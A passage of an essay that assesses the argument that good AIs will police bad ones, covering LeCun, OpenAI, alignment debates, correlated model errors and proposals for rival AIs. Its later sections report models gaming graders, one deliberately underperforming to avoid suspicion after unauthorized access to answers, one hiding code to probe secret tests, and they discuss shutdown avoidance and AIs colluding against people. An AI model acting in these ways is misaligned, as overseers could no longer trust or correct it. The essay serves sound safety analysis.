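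Bostrom then considered the policing argument, that other AIs would restrain one whose controls had failed, and called it "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. He argued that having many AIs doesn't guarantee that they serve people, just as having many competing modern humans did little for the other hominid species. Openness could also make the AIs more alike, because laboratories that share code would also share its flaws. If having many AIs did help with control, one developer might do better by building them all and keeping them balanced, though those AIs would probably be even more alike.

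Bostrom did describe a version that might work, in which many AIs with different goals compete to serve people, as companies do. But companies compete under a state that can enforce the law on all of them. Without such a state, he suggested, the better comparison might be seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as the small principalities hoping to ally with the winner.

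He thought openness had real benefits. It reduced the chance that a small group would capture the future, and it let outsiders find dangers that a project's own staff had reasons to overlook. He considered sharing safety techniques plainly good. He also noted that openness does little harm early on, because the information would spread anyway before it became dangerous. A project could therefore start open and close later. But a project that can close later has made no credible promise to share advanced AI, and such a promise was a main reason for wanting openness.

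### OpenAI closes

OpenAI's founders had already privately agreed to this reversible kind of openness. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the email archive sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour without offering a counterargument.

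Sutskever fairly restated Alexander's argument that if takeoff is sudden and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

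The founders kept using the policing argument. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in draft answers to a Wired fact-checker that he liked the idea of many agents with similar capabilities because "they could keep any one bad actor in check." He also wrote that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI would give away the benefits of all its research, which did not commit it to giving away the research itself. The founders still believed the prediction but no longer accepted premise 6, that publishing is the way to make it come true.

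OpenAI then became less open over several years. In 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version for months, citing the risk of misuse. In 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through a paid interface. The 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI did publish two open-weight language models in August 2025, but they were not its strongest.

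Musk sued in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he alleged that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup", as evidence that he had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.)

The emails show that safety was a reason for closing from the beginning, but not that it was the main reason by 2023. According to OpenAI, its leaders realized in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and a company that raises that much has an obvious motive to keep its best product to itself. Musk's position has changed too. By 2026, Fortune reported, he wanted rival laboratories to review each other's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort. Rivals would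 still check one another, but the rivals would be AI developers, acting before the public had the models.

### LeCun's specialized defender

LeCun came to the policing argument in a different way. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article in Scientific American arguing that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the long Facebook argument that followed. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

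Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a minimal example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance of being switched off, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

Zador objected that pressing the button is risky because the humans may retaliate, or may have built "protector robots" solely to stop other robots from killing people. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, *q* is the chance that the human switches the robot off, and *c* is the chance that pressing the button gets the robot destroyed before it fetches the coffee. The robot's expected value is 1 − *q* if it leaves the human alone and 1 − *c* if it presses the button, so it presses whenever *c* is less than *q*. In Russell's example, *c*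 is zero. Zador's protector robots are meant to make *c* large, but they succeed only if the robot expects them to catch and defeat it.

LeCun himself replied with a series of fallback arguments. He argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards or a way to add more. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. Finally, a second machine built solely to neutralize the first "will win every time", given similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

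This last claim is too strong. A chess program beats a more general machine at chess because both have to play chess. A rogue AI could choose whether to hack a computer, bribe an employee or hide, and a machine built to stop it would need to handle all of these, so it would not be very specialized. LeCun's virus example is also awkward for him because it shows that a weak attacker can kill a much more capable defender.

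Russell found Zador's solution "frankly terrifying, although I suppose the NRA would approve." The NRA, the American gun lobby, is known for saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with one. Bengio, the moderator, took Russell to mean that the defensive robots might make things worse, since they would be armed and could be misaligned too. LeCun replied that defensive AIs would resemble police, not soldiers: "Their 'jurisdiction' would be strictly AI systems, not humans."

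Bengio raised another problem when LeCun proposed that equally powerful AIs could set the objectives of advanced systems. LeCun compared these AIs to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program makes fake images and the discriminator learns to spot them. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the image-maker against one that has stopped learning doesn't work. The image-maker settles on a single output that gets past the discriminator. An AI that people train once and then leave to guard other AIs might have the same weakness.

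### From defensive AI to open weights

Nobody in the 2019 exchange discussed releasing AI publicly. The defensive AI LeCun described could have belonged to a government or a company. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, LeCun defended the decision mainly by arguing that only open access could keep a small group of Silicon Valley engineers from controlling AI, Fast Company Middle East reported.

He joined the two ideas in his January 2024 interview with TIME. He said society could either try to keep AI away from bad people or open it up as widely as possible "so that the bad guys always trail behind". In this argument, openness speeds up progress, which keeps the good side ahead, so the good side's AI wins.

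LeCun's position therefore differs from that of Altman, who wanted AIs of similar strength so that no single one could dominate. LeCun wants the good AIs to be stronger, but faster progress can't achieve that by itself when both sides can download each advance. Openness may not even speed up progress. Bostrom thought that one developer sharing its basic research would probably do so, but that requiring all developers to be open might slow progress by making research less profitable.

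The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a parallel case in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wanted governments and companies to use AI to defend against criminals, hackers and biological attacks, and wanted open-source AI to spread without regulatory barriers. He dismissed the idea of rogue AI because he thinks software has no wants of its own, so his argument covers only misuse. He argued for open source largely on the grounds of competition and student access, and left defense to institutions.

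### How far the police comparison goes

Billy Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for TIME, wrote in his newsletter that he had wanted to scrutinize this position because even stupid AIs can be dangerous if people deploy them badly. When LeCun compared good AIs to police or armies, Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy a gun anywhere. He said the police have a legal monopoly on force, but plenty of other people still have "insanely powerful weapons." When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

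LeCun was right that the police need a monopoly on the *right* to use force, which they can have even in a country full of privately owned guns. But no AI has such a right over other AIs. A state could give that right to an agency that ran defensive systems. The agency would need better models or more hardware than the people it policed, but it would not need them to have its models. This part of the comparison therefore favors a well-equipped public agency over making models free to download.

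The police's advantage in numbers also carries over poorly to AI. Police officers are a small minority of the population, but they cope because most people obey the law unprompted and report what they see, and because a force can send twenty officers to one address. With AI, anyone who has the computing power can run more copies, so the number of decent people is a poor guide to how many AIs are on each side. A defender also may not know where to send help. In the notation of premise 5, a defender who has to guard *N* separate targets equally can spend only *D*/*N* on each, so holding off an attacker who picks one target requires *D* ≥ *NkA*. If a single repair protects every target, as a software update can, the requirement falls to *D* ≥ *kA*.

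The defender also has to find the suspect, and an AI is harder to trace than a person with one body and a past. A copy of an open-weight model can move from one rented machine to another within a day. The hospital's copy and the gang's may be identical, so even a perfect inspection of the weights wouldn't tell the defender which one to stop. In a misuse case, the police can look for the people instead, because somebody has to collect the ransom, but a rogue AI with no owner leaves them no person to look for.

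Courts exist partly because the police make mistakes. A court hears the other side and can reverse a wrong decision, but it takes months. LeCun's rule that defensive AIs would have jurisdiction only over other AIs doesn't keep their mistakes from hurting people, since an AI runs on somebody's computer and does somebody's work. A defensive AI that wrongly shuts down a hospital's scheduling system harms patients. But if it has to wait for a judge, a real attack may be over before it can act. Ordinary courts can still punish the people behind an attack.

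LeCun's critics in 2019 did not press the point that a rogue AI may be hard to deter. Police prevent many crimes they never see because people fear arrest. Criminals who use AI fear arrest too, so deterrence still works against human misuse. A rogue AI can be deterred only if it cares about being shut down, a tendency that Russell described and LeCun considered weak. If LeCun is right, the threat of destruction will do little to restrain a rogue AI, and defenders will have to catch and defeat every one.

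LeCun's phrase "police or armies" also conflates two different arrangements. Police act for a state that is stronger than any offender, while armies have no authority above them and keep the peace, when they do, through deterrence and alliances. In 2019 LeCun insisted on the police comparison and rejected the military one. With open weights and no authority over AIs, armies are the closer match, and the situation again resembles Bostrom's example of seventeenth-century Europe.

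### Sovereignty instead of police

On June 23, 2026, LeCun gave the keynote at a United Nations day on open-source AI in New York. He had left Meta by then and was running a new company, AMI Labs. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of the speech in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun did not argue in the speech that good AI would fight bad AI.

LeCun relied instead on his older argument for a variety of AI assistants, and now warned that other countries' languages, values and politics will suffer if a few American and Chinese companies own all the assistants. His remedy was Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organizations, launched it with LeCun as chief science adviser. Each country would keep its own data and computers and send the others only the numbers its training produced. Everyone could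 then adapt the model to local needs.

He called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" and compared restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century, which he called "medieval obscurantism". He made the same comparison at the VivaTech trade fair and, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, added that email had brought spam and scams, which people had also fixed.

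The policing argument came up only in the conversation after the speech, and only about hacking. According to the United Nations transcript, LeCun said that a system that can find weaknesses in other people's software can also find them in one's own. He said that what matters is whether the good guys are "faster, smarter, better, more numerous than the bad guys", and that they certainly are. He gave no evidence for this and did not say how publishing a model would keep the good guys ahead.

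He no longer proposed using a second AI to defeat one that escaped human control. Instead, he said that future systems, built on a design he is working on, would have limits that no prompt could override. He called today's language models "to some extent intrinsically unsafe" because someone can always find a prompt that their designers didn't foresee. He thinks these models are too limited for this to matter much, but anyone who wants to build an AI defender now has to use them.

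## Whether the defending AIs would themselves be aligned

On June 22, 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. LeCun argued that good people will use their powerful good AIs to stop bad people from making powerful bad ones.

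The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in a commentary, *Munk AI debate* (2023), that this "doesn't work if there are no powerful good AIs". He was objecting to premise 2, that most capable AIs will be well behaved and won't share their flaws.

### No good AI to send

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its developers intend. People may learn how to build very capable AI before they learn how to align it. If that happens, a hospital that wants an AI to defend it will have many to choose from, but nobody will be able to vouch for the goals of any of them. Publishing the weights would give more people access to these untrustworthy AIs without adding any trustworthy ones.

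Byrnes thought this was the main source of his disagreement with LeCun. LeCun believes he knows, at least in outline, how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes expected LeCun's design to produce AIs that pursue their own interests and don't care about people. He wrote that if LeCun came to agree with him about the design, many of LeCun's other arguments would fail too, including the one about good AIs.

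Bengio's essays give reasons to doubt that the defending AIs would be aligned. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he describes an AI that learns from rewards. It can earn them by doing its task well, but also by seizing control of the mechanism that gives them out. An AI that did so would have a reason to stop people from taking back control. In a July 2024 essay answering skeptics, he wrote that nobody currently knows how to make an AI at or above human level reliably behave as its developers intend.

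Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training strengthens whatever produces good scores, and the resulting drives may have little to do with what the trainers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who like sweet things and invented sugar substitutes. If so, it would hardly matter how many projects compete or how careful they are, a conclusion similar to Yudkowsky's in his debate with Hanson.

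That is the strongest form of the claim, but the objection to the policing argument needs only a weaker one. If alignment is possible but slow and expensive, some developers will still build good AIs, and the policing argument then depends on how powerful those AIs are compared with everyone else's. Byrnes says only that powerful good AIs may not exist, so LeCun has to defend his assumption that they will.

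A person can hold this view and still think well of today's models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) from a document originally meant for colleagues there. He called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He leaned toward following what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what an average person would want, though he found the choice close. He remained very worried about future systems.

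Models like today's may be good enough for the misuse version of the argument. A hospital that wants its software checked for security flaws needs a competent tool that follows instructions. The objection that the defenders might be misaligned applies mainly to the rogue-AI version. In that version, the defenders would have to be about as capable as the system they are fighting, so they would come from the same generation of models, whose alignment is in doubt.

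### Designing the goals in

LeCun answers that AI has no built-in drive to dominate, because nobody needs to give it one, and that engineers can design its goals and guardrails as they design other machines. He was already making this argument in a 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

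In the same post, LeCun wrote that an AI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable" to take over the world. He added that if somebody did build one, people could build a narrow AI whose only skill was destroying it. He labeled the post "not being really serious", but three years later he argued in earnest for the same kind of specialized defender.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, assumed the narrow AI was the joke and responded only to the part about malevolence. He wrote that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI, and that the worry was about harm as a side effect of ordinary goals. He quoted Russell's explanation that a system optimizing something that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values.

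For example, a factory AI might be told to maximize production with a budget of 100 to divide between production and cleaning the factory's smoke. Its best plan would then be to spend all 100 on production and nothing on the smoke. The plan involves no malice, and the AI's makers may care a great deal about clean air, but they left it out of the objective.

LeCun could reply that the makers would notice the smoke and add it to the objective, and for a factory he would be right. Engineers learned what cars needed largely by watching them fail. His confidence is reasonable as long as mistakes show up one at a time and the machine doesn't prevent people from correcting them. Muehlhauser and Russell are thinking of a system so capable and widely connected that its first serious mistake can't be undone, so its objective has to include nearly everything that matters from the start.

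Byrnes had noticed a related confusion in the 2023 debate. Fire departments and fire codes usually keep fires from spreading through modern cities, so an outside observer can call such fires a small problem, but the fire chief has to think about them constantly. LeCun took the observer's position that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark took the chief's position that people had to admit the risk to solve it. The prediction that good AIs will stop bad ones is also an observer's prediction, and it will come true only if somebody does the work of making good AIs.

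It is also odd to use LeCun's answer to support the rogue-AI version of the policing argument, because if engineers can reliably build in good goals, few AIs will go wrong by themselves and the defenders will have little to do. The remaining threat is people who leave the guardrails out on purpose, which is misuse. And his claim is about AI built to a new design, not the language models people can download today.

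### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's case for optimism covers the models people already have. In late 2023 they launched the website AI Optimists with an essay titled "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, which they called "a tail risk worth considering" but did not regard as the main danger the world faces. Byrnes disagreed strongly in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, though he welcomed the essay as serious argument.

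Belrose and Pope's central argument is that AI should be easier to shape than a child. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and training adjusts those numbers directly whenever the output is wrong. Nobody can do that to a human brain, yet parents and societies raise mostly decent people with only praise, punishment and example.

Pope had also argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more powerful and diverges from human values, in an essay that won a $50,000 first prize from the foundation Open Philanthropy in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. People who expect a sharp left turn often point to human evolution, in which abilities grew rapidly and the goal of leaving descendants lost much of its influence. Pope answers that evolution had no way to pass on what individuals learned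 during their lives, and that human abilities grew rapidly once culture let this knowledge accumulate across generations. AI training already keeps what it learns, so Pope sees no similar gain available from preserving knowledge that would otherwise be lost.

That is a good reply to one analogy, but it doesn't solve Bengio's problem about rewards. Suppose people train an AI by pressing a thumbs-up button when its answer makes them happy. Throughout training, the AI gets the same scores whether it pursues people's happiness or button presses, so the trainers can't tell from the scores which one it has learned to pursue. Being able to change every number in the network is an advantage, but the trainers have to know which numbers to change. The comparison with children is also less comforting here, since many well-raised people become addicted to drugs that act directly on the brain's reward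 system.

The two sides may also have different kinds of AI in mind. One commenter on Byrnes's essay was most worried about AI much smarter than the smartest humans, and couldn't tell whether Belrose and Pope meant that or language models not much smarter than people. The commenter was also "very optimistic" about the second kind. If each side is right about the AI it has in mind, trustworthy defenders will exist up to roughly human level, and the rogue-AI version of the argument will work against rogue systems no more capable than that.

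Ease of control is also a drawback when weights are published, because a criminal who downloads the model can control it as easily as its developer could. If Belrose and Pope are right, more of the danger comes from misuse and less from misalignment, and whether a particular copy is a "good AI" depends on who trained it last.

### Why many AIs might fail together

The discussion so far has been about whether any single AI can be trusted. The policing argument usually rests on a weaker assumption, that a few AIs will be bad and the rest will outnumber them. Whether that is true depends on why AIs go bad.

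If each of 100 AIs has a 10 percent chance of being bad, the expected number of bad ones is ten in every row of the table.

| Why an AI goes bad | Chance that none of the 100 is bad | Chance that most of them are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes, 10% each | about 1 in 38,000 | less than 1 in a trillion trillion |
| One shared cause, 10% | 90% | 10% |
| A shared cause (1%), otherwise separate causes (about 9.1% each) | about 1 in 14,000 | 1% |

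The first row describes the world that defenders of the policing argument usually have in mind. It is almost certain that some AIs are bad, and almost certain that the good ones outnumber them. In the second row, policing cannot help, because there is a 90% chance that no AI is bad and a 10% chance that none is good.

The third row is probably the most realistic. On nearly every occasion, the good AIs outnumber the bad by about ten to one and the system seems to work. But the chance of a bad majority is still 1 percent, even with 1,000 AIs or a million. A long record of successful policing would also be little evidence about this risk, because the record would look much the same without the shared cause.

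There are good reasons to expect misalignment in different AIs to have shared causes. Training a leading model costs far more than running a copy of it, so most organizations will run copies or lightly adapted versions of a few models. A competitor that trains its own model risks an expensive failure, so the cautious choice is to imitate a method that has already worked. Developers also use existing models to help train new ones, which can pass on flaws. All of this could happen without a single dominant AI, since many companies could offer thousands of products that rely on much the same training method.

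Two things could still make AIs quite different from one another, even if their developers share a learning method. First, organizations adapt models to their own purposes with their own data, and this last stage of training may affect a model's goals as well as its skills. Second, somebody can retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly, so that both good and bad versions of the same model exist. Because good AIs do exist in that second case, it is one more reason why the shared-flaw objection weakens the misuse version of the argument less than the rogue-AI version.

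A shared flaw is also easier to study than many separate ones. If someone finds it in one model, developers know what to look for in the others, and open weights let more people look. But someone has to find it before the defending AIs are needed, and a flaw that appears only when a model has real power may not show up in testing.

LeCun's own proposal for variety illustrates the difficulty. National assistants adapted from Project Tapestry's shared model could disagree about history and religion and still inherit the same weakness from that model.

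### How alike are the mistakes of today's models?

Shared goals are hard to measure, so the best data are on shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public collections of results, one from the AI platform Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and one from Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions).

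On HELM, where every question has three wrong options, two models guessing at random would agree a third of the time when both are wrong. Actual pairs of models agreed 60 percent of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so chance agreement there is about 13 percent, but actual pairs agreed 42 percent of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

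Some of this agreement comes from similarities in how the models were built and who built them. On Hugging Face, sharing a basic architecture added nearly 8 percentage points to the agreement rate, and having the same developer added almost 7. But models from different companies also made the same mistakes, and more accurate models did so more often. According to the study's regression on HELM, when two models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time if both are of average accuracy, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation above it. One model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of the cases where both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

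These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Good multiple-choice questions include a tempting wrong answer, and models with nothing else in common may all choose it. If the answer key has errors, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. This would also make the best models look the most alike, since faulty questions make up a bigger share of their few recorded errors.

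A hiring experiment in the same study more closely resembles the policing argument's group of AI guards. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If twenty firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a bad fit for the job, so part of the agreement reflects accuracy rather than error. But an applicant rejected by one firm had roughly a 27 percent chance of being rejected by the other nineteen, compared with 0.4 percent under random rankings. An attack that gets past one AI guard may likewise be much more likely to get past all the others than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

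AIs that police other AIs would have to judge their work, and similarity affects that too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. It starts from the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 percent, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.5. The full measure also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

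The researchers then had nine open-weight models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers corrected for the models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as correct 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41). Picking a judge from another company reduces this problem only if the judge differs from the model it is judging.

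Goel and colleagues also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. However, they found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers improves more if the two differ. So mixed teams of AIs are worth having, but the most capable models, which a defender would most want on the team, differ least from one another.

The judging experiments by Kim and colleagues point to another problem with using open-weight models to watch over stronger closed ones. A judge that gets a question wrong can't give another model credit for the right answer. Judges therefore tended to underrate models more accurate than themselves and overrate less accurate ones. A defender several months behind the system it is checking would often be judging a model more accurate than itself.

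### Whether training gives different models the same goals

Two AIs can make the same mistake in chemistry without having similar goals. Whether AIs' goals also converge is an open research question. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, named two central questions in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026): whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

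The suspected common cause is reinforcement learning. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This repeats the thumbs-up problem on a large scale. A model whose goal is to do the task properly behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score whenever the grader rewards proper work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a model is following the grader. They trained two copies of the same model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each doing what it believes the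 grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of an open-weight model that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right one each time. They then tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

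| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership on harmless matters of programming style, too. When the conflict was between two other parties, the model's preferences changed comparatively little over the run.

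This is one run at one company, and it shows what training for capability can do without the safety training that a released model goes through. But Højmark and colleagues collected signs of the same tendency elsewhere. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests.

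A defending AI with this flaw would do its job well whenever it expected someone to check. It would also pass the tests people use to choose a defender, because those tests are graded. Højmark and colleagues expect the behavior to go wrong where oversight is missing or mistaken. Those conditions would apply in a fight with a rogue AI that is moving faster than people can follow.

Several research groups have tried to work out when such traits spread, borrowing from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which says how the average level of a trait *z* changes when carriers of the trait reproduce at different rates *w*:

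change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w* + a transmission term.

In training, *w* is how strongly the algorithm reinforces a given output. The covariance term is positive whenever the trait tends to appear alongside high-scoring outputs, even if it didn't contribute to the score. The experimenters trained a model for 20 steps on grade-school math and tracked three patterns of activity inside it. They kept the patterns themselves from changing, which removes the transmission term. A pattern's initial correlation with correct answers predicted whether it would become more or less common, but not by how much.

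The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole behaviors. Each batch of training increases a behavior in proportion to π × *Ā*, where π is the share of attempts that show it and *Ā* is its average scoring advantage. A habit found in 10 percent of attempts therefore spreads ten times as fast at first as an equally well-rewarded habit found in 1 percent. The developers found that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning predicts its later behavior, but that a behavior's frequency can change greatly in between. Predictions that used both π and *Ā* were more accurate.

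If this is right, two companies that start from models with similar tendencies and reward similar behavior can end up with the same flaw, even if they share no code. Companies competing to sell programming assistants are likely to do both.

Broader training may make the problem worse. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking likelier, because a trick that works in one kind of task is useless in the next, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, puts such arguments into a general framework for measuring why traits become more common. It makes the same prediction for training that becomes more varied without using more computing power. Nobody has shown that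 all the leading models are converging on reward-seeking, but the pressure these researchers describe would affect the models of every developer that trains this way.

The same mechanism can spread good traits. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, in realistic scenarios, improved its behavior on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public tools and found the same effect in GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. After the training, it was also harder to corrupt the model by giving it a bad character to play. The results were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

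They published their code and data along with the trained model. A method that reliably made models trustworthy would support premise 2 more than any particular set of weights would, because every developer could use it, including those who keep their models closed. But if the method had a hidden fault, every model trained with it could have that fault.

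## Whether AIs would check each other or cooperate against people

If training gives all the leading AIs the same wrong goal, having many of them doesn't protect people. But if they end up with different goals and none of them dominates, then according to premise 3 they will watch and restrain each other. That could keep people safe even if most of the AIs don't care about humans at all. However, the AIs might instead settle their differences at people's expense.

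### Brin's rival AIs

The hope that rival machines will check each other predates today's AI. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* traces it to a book of that name by the roboticist Hans Moravec. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, gives a detailed recent version in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for WIRED. He doubts that regulators can keep up with AIs that keep getting smarter. He would instead reward other AIs, which can keep up, for exposing bad behavior, and lawmakers would not have to define that behavior in advance.

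An AI can't earn a reward or a reputation unless others can tell it apart from other AIs, which is hard when it can copy itself. Brin therefore wants every powerful AI to have a registered identity, anchored in a "Soul Kernel", a record in one specific piece of hardware. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but anyone dealing with it could query the kernel, as an official checks a driver's license.

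Brin (2023) gives more detail about the incentives in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* An AI that exposed a rival's faults might earn memory or processor time. One that grew large and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, which would keep the competitors roughly equal. He expects some AIs to cheat, and he agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees. By March 2026, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he wanted to require a digital license for every AI agent and to use "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones.

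The proposal's weak point is that someone has to judge the AIs' accusations. A version of it in Reason (2024) compares the rival AIs to lawyers, whom people already set against each other. But lawyers argue before a judge who can follow both of them. If AIs are more capable than their human judges, as Brin expects, an AI may be rewarded as much for inventing a fault as for finding one. The scheme should work best where evidence is hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI that accuses another of leaving a hole in a bank's software can demonstrate the hole, but it may have nothing to show if the accusation is of secretly planning a coup.

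Licensing is also hard to apply to open-weight models, since a copy can run on a private machine without being registered. Banks and customers could refuse to deal with unlicensed AIs, which would hurt an AI that needs customers but not one that steals what it needs.

### A law that AIs need too

Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) relies on AIs' interest in a shared legal system. Hanson asked his undergraduates what kind of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, short-lived, low-status ones. He thought this was as misguided as wanting only sickly immigrants. He argued that a person choosing a new country wants useful trading partners and little crime, and doesn't much care how its people answer surveys about their values.

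Hanson wrote that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good partners. Once robots are far more capable, people will be like retirees abroad, who have little work to offer and live on what they own, so they will need the robots to respect their property. He expected this to go well if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves". A reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. In Hanson's view, they would have to buy the material.

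He did not explain in the post why much stronger AIs would keep enforcing a law that protected people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, tries to explain this. It treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. An AI that wants to rob people has to recruit a majority, weighted by power, and anyone it approaches may report it. The robbery would also set a precedent, so some of the AIs that took part would have reason to fear being next. Neither reason depends on compassion, which AIs may lack.

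Whether AIs would gain by seizing people's wealth can depend on how much the precedent would endanger their own. Suppose people own 2 percent of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the 2 percent and share it in proportion to what they already have, each becomes about 2 percent richer. An AI would lose on average if the seizure added 5 percentage points to its chance of later losing everything in the same way, but would gain if it added only half a point.

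According to the LessWrong post, a clear dividing line between people and AIs could make the added risk that small. Every AI would know which side the others were likely to take, so a conspirator would have less need to recruit them one by one. The AIs could also treat robbing people as a special case that threatened none of them. The post recommends blurring the line with many kinds of machines and human–machine mixtures, trade and friendship between people and AIs, and above all one legal system for everyone.

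The number of AIs that hold power also matters. If three of them are as strong as everyone else combined, they can plot more easily than millions could. Hanson's law would therefore be less secure with a few leading systems than with many strong ones.

### A bargain between two AIs and humanity

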